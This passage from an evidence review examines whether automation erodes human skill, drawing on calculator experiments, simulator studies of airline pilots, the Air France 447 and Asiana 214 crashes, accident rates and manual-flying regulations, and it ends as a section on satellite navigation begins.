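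In the first experiment, the calculator added 15 per cent to two answers. It gave the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and only 21 per cent of the students who used it showed any suspicion. It gave 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of about 564, and only 7 per cent showed any. At the end, just four of the 120 students who had used a faulty calculator said they had doubted it.

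In the second experiment, the calculator added 120 per cent, which made the grandmother about 114 years old. This time 61 per cent showed suspicion, but only 15 per cent did so on the division problem. The calculator also gave a negative answer for −9 × −7, and 58 per cent of those who used it for that problem questioned the result. When it gave 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, 26 per cent questioned it. In the third experiment, the chance to win a gift card for a good score improved students' overall results but did not make them more suspicious.

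These failures are automation bias. They don't show that calculators had weakened anyone's arithmetic, because nobody ran the same test on students who had grown up without them. But in all three experiments, students with better number skills were more likely to notice the errors. That supports the need claim, at least for the number sense used to recognize that an answer is far too big, but it doesn't show that anyone needs long division. Real calculators rarely get a sum wrong, but people often press the wrong key, and a mistyped digit or misplaced decimal point can produce an error as large as those in the second experiment.

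A calculator is also no use until someone has decided which operation to carry out, as Cockcroft had pointed out. In the second experiment, only seven of 120 students correctly simplified −5.25², which is negative because the square applies only to the 5.25. Most students squared the number on the calculator and then wrongly decided that the minus signs cancelled out.

### Was the panic wrong, or did teaching prevent the loss?

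Many people now remember the dispute as a false alarm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), which uses calculators as a precedent for AI, cites the two meta-analyses as evidence that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. That is fair, but "operational skills" is a broad category. On tests without calculators, Ellington found a gain of 0.17 in operational skills but no gain in calculation itself. The better argument that it was a false alarm is that researchers looked for general harm to unaided arithmetic in dozens of trials and did not find it.

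The other explanation is that the predicted harm didn't happen because schools acted on the warning. They kept teaching number facts, and examiners kept calculators out of some exams. Foxman and Duffin concluded that there were two proven ways for pupils to become good with numbers. They can learn mental calculation before they get calculators, or learn the two together, as in the English project. The poor result in Grade 4 also fits this explanation, since those children were still learning their tables. Adam Smith's proviso about schooling for factory workers raised the same difficulty in telling whether a warning was wrong or was heeded.

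But nobody has shown that the damage appears when the teaching stops. Primary schools hardly used calculators, so pupils may have needed little protection from them.

A trial that varied both calculators and teaching would help to separate these explanations. Suppose some schools cut back on arithmetic lessons and others don't, half of each group allow calculators freely, and all the pupils take a test without calculators several years later. Suppose also that pupils with full lessons score 70 per cent with or without calculators in class, as the existing trials would suggest, and pupils with fewer lessons and no calculators score 60. If pupils with fewer lessons and free use of calculators also score about 60, the calculators did no harm of their own. If they score 45, calculators did cause a loss, which full lessons had been hiding. The first result would support the argument in Jones and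 Tanner (1998) that the problem was the way schools taught numeracy, "with or without calculators".

Few schools would volunteer for such a trial, but old records might provide a substitute. In the early 1980s, some English examination boards banned calculators and a few allowed them freely. Researchers could compare how well adults who took their exams under different rules do arithmetic without a calculator, ideally alongside records of how much arithmetic their schools taught. Repeating a test on representative samples of adults would also avoid the problem of changing university admissions.

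On the present evidence, the four claims score as follows.

| Claim | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disuse | Mixed | Many schools kept up written and mental practice, but 60 per cent of students in one experiment used a calculator for −9 × −7 |
| Loss | Mixed | Trials found no general harm, but pupils did worse in Grade 4, and university students' arithmetic has declined for unknown reasons |
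| Need | Mixed | Number sense helps people catch errors, but few people need long division or logarithm tables |
| Net harm | Unsupported | Calculator classes did slightly better at problem solving and no worse overall at unaided calculation |

The net harm score applies only to schools. Nobody has compared the mistakes adults fail to notice when using calculators with the mistakes they would have made on paper.

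## Autopilots and pilots' flying skills

In 1971, before computers had taken over much of the airliner cockpit, the psychologists Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment on how fast pilots forget. People learned to fly on instruments (without looking outside), stopped flying for four months and then took another test. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Casner, Geven and colleagues, they could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, provided they had learned to do so thoroughly. But they had become much worse at mental tasks such as remembering the next step in a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong. The three psychologists concluded that hand-eye skills need only occasional practice, while mental skills need frequent practice however well people learn them.

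Airline pilots who use an autopilot, however, don't stop flying. They can switch it off for practice and rehearse the mental work by checking what it does. Much of the dispute over autopilots is about whether pilots do these things and whether that is enough to maintain their skills.

How much skill manual flying takes also depends on which automation is off. An autopilot moves the controls, an autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. Another system monitors for faults. A flight director calculates which way the pilot should steer and shows it as a cue on the display. A pilot who switches off only the autopilot can still follow the flight director's cues. Flying without those cues, which pilots call flying on raw data, takes much more skill.

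### The warnings of 1980 and 1983

In the NASA report *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) predicted that automation would probably make pilots worse at manual tasks they had once learned well. They knew of no accident or incident attributed to such a loss, so their evidence came from people who trained pilots. Copilots on large, highly automated jets often became captains on smaller, older ones, and trainers noticed that some of their skills had declined. One training manager wrote that good copilots seemed inactive or complacent when they went back to the Boeing 707 after as little as eight or nine months on the automated Lockheed L-1011. The airline doubled their en-route training.

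The trainers thought they could remedy this by asking copilots to switch off the automation for a while before changing aircraft. Many pilots were already doing this on their own. Wiener and Curry therefore predicted a loss that practice might prevent, but they did not say how quickly the skills would fade or how much practice would be enough.

Three years later, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the best-known version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her paper was mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from aircraft. By late 2016, about 1,800 scholarly works had cited it, roughly three times as many as had cited Wiener and Curry's, according to Strauch's tribute of the same title.

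Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Because something has usually already gone wrong by then, taking over requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice. Her argument contains at least five predictions, which need different tests.

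| Prediction | Bainbridge's reason | A suitable test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control skill fades | Without practice, people lose their feel for how far to move a control and when | Test the same people's manual control before and after years with automation |
| Seldom-used knowledge becomes hard to retrieve | Recall depends on how often people use what they know | Give experienced operators problems that the automation normally solves |
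| Later generations lack the skills of the first | People develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results | Compare newcomers with the first generation at the same career stage |
| Monitoring fails | People can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour | Measure attention and count missed faults |
| The most reliable systems need the most training | Operators rarely have to step in, so they get little practice | Compare reliable and unreliable systems whose operators have had equal training |

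Losing manual control skills and finding knowledge harder to retrieve are both forms of skill decay. Bainbridge also predicted never-skilling. She worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Monitoring depends on attention, so it can fail even if nobody has lost any skill.

She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practise on a simulator. Airline pilots already do some of both. Tests of working pilots therefore measure how much skill they keep with some continued practice, just as the calculator trials tested pupils who were still having arithmetic lessons.

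### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Casner and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how well the two kinds of skill survive. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, all volunteers, in a NASA simulator for about five hours. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours, about 73 per cent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. That leaves about 4,800 hours in aircraft without one, so most of the pilots had probably done a lot of navigation without the computer.

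None of the 16 pilots ever practised navigating by radio beacon alone, although all had trained thoroughly in it when they learned to fly. Eleven flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on at least some of the time, but only two ever switched off both.

The researchers tested hand control by asking the pilots to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away without landing. They counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude or more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, or went so far off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale.

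During the arrival, pilots missed an assigned speed 4 times out of 48 on autopilot, 11 times by hand with the flight director, and 7 times by hand on raw data. These differences were not statistically significant. Pilots rarely went off course. They had more trouble during the missed approach, when they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 in one of the two hand-flying conditions and twice in the other. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were largely intact, though a little rusty. That seems right for staying on course but somewhat too favorable for controlling speed.

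The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. They then lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart but failed to descend to it. Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, and passed at least two nautical miles east of the point where the missed approach should begin. Three others misjudged that point by at least three miles. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the errors on the researchers' list.

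Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. In two of them, one altimeter or heading indicator gave false readings while others in the cockpit stayed correct. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
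| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but they often followed the faulty instrument anyway. All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at most twice, and the other half triggered it 4 to 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

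### Mind-wandering and the limits of the test

An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes during the flight whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, compared with 5 per cent when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly correlated with errors in hand control.

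Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their mental skills in practice by following what the computer is doing, and lose them if they let their thoughts drift. The data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that easily distracted people may make more mistakes when tested, whatever their habits over the previous ten years. The correlation is also imprecise, because with only 16 pilots, a measured value of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

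A bigger weakness is that these pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers, and there was no comparison group from cockpits without automation. Pilots in 1970 might have made some of the same mistakes. The conditions were also hard, because most of the pilots had never flown to the simulated airport, and the copilot, who was working with the researchers, did only what the pilots asked and never pointed out an error. The experiment therefore shows that experienced pilots navigated poorly without their computers, but it doesn't show how much their skills had declined.

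### Larger tests of hand control

Other researchers have tested more pilots, but mostly on hand control. For a doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. They flew an approach on raw data with one engine shut down and a crosswind, and then a missed approach. An examiner rated 78 per cent of them good and 22 per cent tolerable. All had just completed their annual licence check in a simulator, so they were probably in better form than usual.

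The pilots had flown an average of three manual approaches in the previous month, with a range of zero to ten. Those who had flown more of these approaches held their speed more steadily (a correlation of −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed). Total flying hours made no significant difference. Hours in older, less automated aircraft were related to how smoothly pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately they flew.

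Ebbatson looked at more than 70 measures of performance, so about four would have passed the usual significance test by chance. Twelve were significantly related to recent practice, all in the expected direction, and six to career hours in older aircraft. The evidence for recent practice is therefore much better, although only two of the twelve measures concerned the aircraft's height or speed, and the rest concerned how the pilots moved the controls. Pilots also have some choice about when to fly by hand. Those who are good at it may do it more often, which would produce the same pattern even if practice had no effect.

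Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues in Munich reduced that problem in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. They tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers (copilots) from one European airline. The airline chose nearly all of them at random and scheduled the test as part of their work, so pilots who were keen on flying by hand could not just volunteer. Near the end of a simulated night flight the autopilot failed, and the pilots had to land by following two radio beams, the localizer for left and right and the glide slope for height. Licensing rules allow a deviation of up to one dot on the display. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded that limit at some point, compared with two of the 30 first officers.

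The captains were also 20 years older on average, so age might explain the gap. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) addressed this in *Flying the Needles* by adding short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, for a total of 126 pilots. The 126 probably include most of the original 57, so the two results are not independent. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same pilots, gives the make-up of the four groups.

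| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Haslbeck and Hörmann found that the best predictor of accuracy was whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul, and the long-haul pilots did worse. If age were the main problem, the short-haul captains would have flown less accurately than the younger long-haul first officers, and if total experience mattered most, the long-haul captains would have flown best. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or the time since flight school.

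However, the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul pilots' A320, though Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Haslbeck and colleagues also found constant small corrections in 78 per cent of short-haul pilots' glide slope results, against 57 per cent of long-haul pilots' results. The long-haul pilots more often held a steady path and tolerated a small error. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a difference in flying style, although the researchers had told everyone to fly as accurately as possible.

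A more basic problem with this comparison is that long-haul pilots land rarely because their flights are long, and they would land rarely even without autopilots. Short-haul pilots use autopilots too. The Munich results are good evidence that precise control fades without practice, but they don't show how much of the lost practice is due to automation.

In a 1995 experiment, Veillette compared airline pilots who flew an older version of a jet, with little automation, to pilots who flew a highly automated version of the same basic aircraft. When both groups flew by hand in a simulator, the pilots of the automated version strayed significantly further from the correct path. But Ebbatson points out that Veillette did not collect detailed records of each pilot's experience, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

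### Why the results seem to conflict

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reached the gloomiest conclusion about hand flying. He had 30 pilots from American airlines fly five manoeuvres on raw data, without a briefing. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence and 3 was the basic level for instrument flying. The average grade was below the licence standard on every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for take-off to less than 2.4 for holding, which means flying a set pattern while waiting to land. Yet every pilot had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could use raw data to fly an approach, a missed approach and a take-off with an engine failure.

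Casner and colleagues thought hand-eye skills were mostly intact, but they used a much more lenient standard than Gillen, which helps explain why their conclusion seems to contradict this result. They counted an approach as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. In Gillen's test, staying there for more than ten seconds was a major deviation that earned a 2. A pilot could therefore earn a mediocre 3 from Gillen's examiner and still make no error by Casner's standard. Surprise may also have lowered Gillen's grades, because pilots usually know what a licence test will involve and can prepare for it.

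Whether a test detects a difference in flying skill can depend on how it measures errors. In the first Munich study, the long-haul captains' largest drift above the glide slope averaged 0.80 dots, compared with 0.48 for the first officers. The difference in precision is substantial, but both averages are within the one-dot limit, so a test that counted only large errors would have missed most of it. The 747 pilots in Casner's experiment also flew a long-haul type, and they may have lost as much precision as the Munich captains without the researchers noticing.

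Gillen's results also seem to conflict with the Munich studies, because he found no significant difference between pilots of large jets, who land rarely, and pilots of smaller ones, who land often. But he had only 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, so he could easily have missed a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. The pilots of large jets had also spent more time in older aircraft, which might have helped them. And frequent landings may give little practice in raw-data flying if the flight director is on for most of them.

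These studies suggest that pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise, but that most can still keep a working aircraft roughly where it should be. They seem to have more trouble with the mental work. Gillen's pilots got their lowest grades for holding, where they had to keep track of their position without a map, and Casner's pilots had similar trouble. Mengelkoch found the same pattern, and in the laboratory studies pooled by Arthur and colleagues, people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

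### How the predictions have fared

Bainbridge was right that control skill fades, though working pilots have lost less of it than her description of an expert becoming a novice might suggest. Her prediction about seldom-used knowledge seems to have held up better. The 747 pilots had years of experience navigating without a computer, and nearly all of them made mistakes when they had to do it again.

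Her prediction about later generations is largely untested, because most pilots in these studies learned to fly by hand before moving to automated airliners. Ebbatson's sample included some who had spent almost their whole careers in automated aircraft, and they did not fly measurably less accurately than others with similar total hours. This is mild evidence against her prediction, but only for hand control. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result depends on thorough early training and might not hold if airlines and flight schools cut that training back.

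The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Pilots' minds wandered more when the automation was on, as she would have expected, but they noticed 47 of the 48 instrument faults. However, pilots expect trouble in a simulator and may be less alert on a routine overnight flight. None of these studies compared systems that fail often with systems that rarely fail, so they don't show whether pilots need the most training for the most reliable systems.

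Pilots seem to fly by hand less than they used to. In a 1985 survey that Ebbatson describes, Curry found that 87 per cent of pilots who had recently moved to the automated Boeing 767 tried to fly by hand as much as possible on every flight. Over 80 per cent strongly agreed that the new technology could erode manual skills, but only 63 per cent thought their own had suffered. Two decades later, 77 per cent of Ebbatson's pilots thought their skills had suffered, and the average pilot made three manual approaches in a month of 25 flights. Many of Gillen's pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but probably not all of them flew on raw data.

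The need and net-harm claims depend on accident records, so the scores here cover only disuse and loss.

| Claim | Controlling the aircraft by hand | Navigating and diagnosing faults unaided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disuse | Mixed: many pilots still switch off the autopilot, but few also switch off the flight director | Supported: none of the 16 pilots practised navigating by beacon, and fewer than half practised puzzling instrument readings |
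| Loss | Mixed: pilots with little recent practice are less precise, but most stay within licence limits | Supported: experienced pilots made frequent errors, in line with earlier research on forgetting |

The score for loss in navigation and diagnosis is the least certain of the four, because it is based on one small experiment without a baseline and on older research with people who had stopped flying. Airlines could improve the evidence quite cheaply by adding a short navigation exercise without the computer to the regular simulator checks that pilots already take. Within a few years, they could see whether the same pilots were getting worse.

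## Airline accidents and the rules on manual flying

Simulator tests measure how well pilots fly without automation, but it takes accident investigations and accident rates to judge how often a flight depends on that ability and whether automation has made flying safer overall. Critics of cockpit automation often cite two crashes in which crews lost control of aircraft that could still fly.

### Air France 447

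On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. According to the official French investigation, the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot switched off. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

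The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled within a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't identify the stall either. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

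The emergency had required very little flying. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed height if the copilot had left the controls alone.

The BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time. None of the crews appears to have carried out the prescribed procedure, and four did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. The BEA could study only flights with good enough records, so these 13 don't give a success rate. But they suggest that airline crews could often cope with this failure without following the procedure.

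### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good visibility, without the radio beam that normally guides the descent. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes how the aircraft got too high. The pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to bring it down faster, but it started to climb because it was below the altitude selected on the autopilot. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that does not control speed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change.

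At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, with its engines still at idle. The crew should have abandoned the approach at that point. At about 200 feet they realised they were too low and too slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer could. It hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

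### Lost skill, missing training or confusion

Both crews flew badly, but there are several possible reasons for that. The table sorts the investigators' findings by the explanation they support.

| Explanation | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill decay | The copilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for an earlier aircraft type | Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet |
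| Missing training | The copilots had no in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there | The pilot had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without the guiding beam, except in a simulator |
| Confusion about the automation | No message told the crew that the speed readings disagreed, the flight director at times cued the pilot to raise the nose, and the stall warning cut out when measured speed fell below 60 knots | The pilot switched off automatic speed control without meaning to, and neither Boeing's manuals nor Asiana's training explained the system adequately |

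The evidence for missing training and confusion is much stronger than the evidence for decay. To establish decay, investigators would have to show that these pilots could once have handled the situation. In the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the Asiana crash, an investigator describes the pilot as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills", but he may never have had those skills. The Flight Safety Foundation, in another account of the investigation, blames his lack of exposure to this kind of approach and reports that Asiana has since added such approaches to its training.

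The Air France copilots' lack of practice at high altitude looks more like never-skilling. Airlines have to use the autopilot at cruising height to keep aircraft the required distance apart, so pilots get almost no chance to learn to fly there by hand. Skill decay may have contributed too. An internal Air France safety review cited by the BEA found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. This finding fits the Munich simulator results, but it doesn't show whether those pilots had ever been better.

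Whatever their cause, both crashes support the need claim, because the pilots had to fly by hand after the automation disconnected on one flight and a pilot turned it off on the other. Pilots have also prevented disasters. After birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 in 2009, the captain ditched in the Hudson River, which investigators judged the most survivable choice. They also credited the aircraft's automatic protection against flying at too steep an angle. The need claim therefore counts as supported. But the Air France copilots needed to understand what had happened more than they needed fine manual control, and so did the 747 pilots who got lost in Casner's simulator.

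### Manual handling errors in 60 per cent of accident reports

Two crashes can't show how common such failures are. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of experts from US government and industry, draws on a larger sample. The group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, 734 reports that pilots and controllers had submitted about their own experiences, and data from trained observers who had sat in on 9,155 ordinary flights. Investigators had identified a manual handling error as a factor in over 60 per cent of the accident reports, or at least 16 of the 26.

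The category was broad. For the observed flights, it included missing a taxiway and choosing the wrong flap setting. For the accidents, it included mismanaging the autothrottle and failing to take control because nobody had noticed that the autopilot was off. Some of these errors come from confusion about the automation, and a pilot who flies very well by hand could still make them.

A more serious limitation is that the sample does not show how often such accidents happen, as the working group warned. The group chose accidents that involved the systems it was studying. Sixteen accidents would make up the same percentage of the sample whether they occurred in ten million flights or a hundred million, but the risk would be ten times higher in the first case. The sample also leaves out errors that did not lead to an accident, whether or not pilots corrected them. On the observed flights, 97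 per cent of unstabilised approaches (those outside the limits for speed, descent rate or position, like Asiana's) ended in a safe landing, though some landings were a little long or otherwise imperfect.

The group also did not establish that skills had declined. Nearly everyone it interviewed at airlines, manufacturers and a training organisation raised the possibility, but few had direct evidence, because airlines don't usually collect data on manual handling.

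### How safety can improve while skill falls

Neither an accident report nor a skills test can settle whether automation does net harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose an airline industry makes ten million flights before automation and ten million after. Automation makes emergencies a tenth as common, but pilots get less practice and are five times as likely to mishandle one.

| | Before automation | After automation |
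| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that the crew mishandles one | 2% | 10% |
| Accidents | 20 | 10 |

If automation cuts emergencies to a tenth of their original number but makes pilots five times as likely to mishandle each one, accidents fall by half. Pilots would have to become more than ten times as likely to mishandle an emergency before automation increased accidents. Yet an investigator who read only the accident reports would find a mishandled emergency behind every crash, both before and after automation.

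The loss of skill still causes accidents. If pilots could regain their old ability while keeping the automation, they would mishandle 2 per cent of 100 emergencies, causing two accidents instead of ten. So a warning about lost skill can be wrong about net harm and still point to eight accidents worth preventing. Extra practice would be worthwhile only if it prevented more accidents than it caused.

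The mishandling rate could also rise without any loss of skill. If automation handles the easy emergencies and leaves pilots the hard ones, pilots will mishandle a larger share of the emergencies they face, even if they fly as well as ever.

### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

The best available test of net harm is to compare accident rates for aircraft with different amounts of automation. Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations. The fourth began with the A320 in 1988, according to Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*. In these aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Third-generation jets already had flight management computers, so comparing the third and fourth generations shows the effect of adding more automation to aircraft that already had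 a lot.

Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91 per cent lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation ones. By the end of 2025, fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights and gone ten years without a fatal loss-of-control accident. The aircraft flying as Air France 447 was also fourth-generation, but it crashed after its computers had turned off its stall protection.

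Airbus sells these aircraft, so it benefits if the comparison favors them. Newer jets may also fly more often for airlines that have better training and maintenance and use better airports. But the improvement is in exactly the kind of accident that the protection is meant to prevent, so automation probably caused much of the improvement.

The accident rate for all airlines is also low. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives the airline trade association's count of 51 accidents in about 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board, but none was a loss of control in flight.

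In 1980 Wiener and Curry suggested that cockpit automation might already have gone past the best level. If they meant that further automation would make flying more dangerous, the evidence is strongly against them. Designers have since added much more, and the most automated generation of airliners has the best record on loss-of-control accidents. A weaker version of their claim could still be true, because accident rates can't show that airlines now have the best mix of automation and manual practice. In the invented example, automation halves the number of accidents, but more practice could still save lives.

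The net-harm claim therefore scores as unsupported. Accident rates should have revealed a large overall harm, and they moved in the opposite direction.

### Rules and advice on manual flying

Regulators have mostly responded with advice. In January 2013, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued *Manual Flight Operations*, a one-page safety alert encouraging airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. It cited an increase in handling errors but gave no figures. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) urged the airline to change its automation policy to include more manual flying in both settings.

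Three years after the alert, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) concluded that the FAA didn't know whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but they had no industry-wide data to check this. Of nine randomly selected airlines, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

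Testing had gaps as well. A pilot who conducted official evaluations told the Inspector General's office that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could. The FAA had issued a stronger rule in November 2013 requiring simulator training in manually flown arrivals and departures, stalls, and the loss of reliable airspeed, but airlines did not have to comply until 2019.

In 2022 the FAA issued further guidance on flightpath management, which means controlling an aircraft's course, height and speed by hand or through automation. The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious about pilots practising manual flying with passengers on board. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) notes that the American guidance allows extensive manual flying on normal flights, and says that airlines should first assess the conditions carefully, including weather, traffic and the crew's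 experience. It also recommends that airlines use flight data to weigh the benefits of practice against any loss of precision. These recommendations are not mandatory, and European airlines' policies range from using full automation except at take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height.

Some rules require recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) compares such rules for American airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators.

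| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft within 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
| Further requirements | Regular proficiency checks | An annual operating test, annual practice of specified abnormal events, and 40 hours of supervised work after falling below the minimum |

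The American rule requires so few landings that a pilot can satisfy it and still be rusty. The long-haul pilots in the Munich study landed on average more than twice as often as the rule requires, yet they were less precise than their short-haul colleagues. The nuclear rules seem better suited to rare emergencies, because ordinary shifts in a well-run plant provide little practice at handling them. But an event is easier to handle in training, when everyone expects it, than when it comes as a surprise, as the BEA found when it examined how Air France's pilots had trained.

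### Whether the rules have restored any skill

The latest international survey mainly shows what airline managers think. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes answers from training heads and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Thirty per cent admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Most favoured practice on ordinary flights, but some said pilots avoided it for fear that monitoring software would flag their mistakes. EASA's advice to watch flight data closely is meant to make such practice safer, but it could therefore discourage pilots from practising.

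Halldale also reports a separate analysis of data from one airline outside Europe, in which 25 to 30 per cent of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. That suggests poor technique, although their landings weren't necessarily bad. Without earlier data from the same airline, the analysis doesn't show that pilots' skills declined there, or worldwide.

Nobody has shown that any of these measures restored pilots' skills. Gan and Gan reviewed the evidence from aviation and other fields and found none that isolates how a change in practice affects later unaided performance. Falling accident rates don't prove that skills recovered, since better aircraft could lower those rates even if pilots' skills were still declining.

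More practice probably helps, judging by simulator studies of recent flying. But regulators don't know how much practice pilots need, or whether a simulator is enough. The FAA's training rule was a good chance to find out, because airlines had about five years to prepare for it. If some airlines had started the new exercises earlier than others, and all had given their pilots the same surprise test before and after, regulators could have compared the early and late starters to measure how much skill the training restored.

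## Satellite navigation and finding one's way

A satellite navigation device keeps track of where a vehicle is and what comes next, much as a flight computer does for a pilot. Experienced pilots made mistakes in these tasks when researchers took the computer away. In May 2000 the United States stopped deliberately reducing the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal, and within a few years drivers could buy devices that gave turn-by-turn directions.

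Warnings soon followed, including one quoted in *GPS versus maps versus direct experience* (Nova, 2008) that a walker whose batteries failed would be "instantly lost with no idea how to get back safely". Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs had raised a similar worry in 2005 about the Inuit, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) explain in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* that the direct route on a GPS screen ignores whether the ground is safe, and that a hunter who depends on the device could die if it breaks. Other critics went further and predicted that years of following instructions would weaken the ability to learn new places.

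These warnings involve three abilities, which satellite navigation could affect differently:

- Following a route means getting to a destination, whether from directions or from memory.
- Building a mental map means learning how places lie in relation to each other, so that someone can point towards home or work out a shortcut.
- Fixing a position without electronics means working out where you are from landmarks, compass bearings or the stars.

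Most of the research is about drivers and pedestrians, who need the first two. Ships' officers also need the third.

### What people learn while following directions

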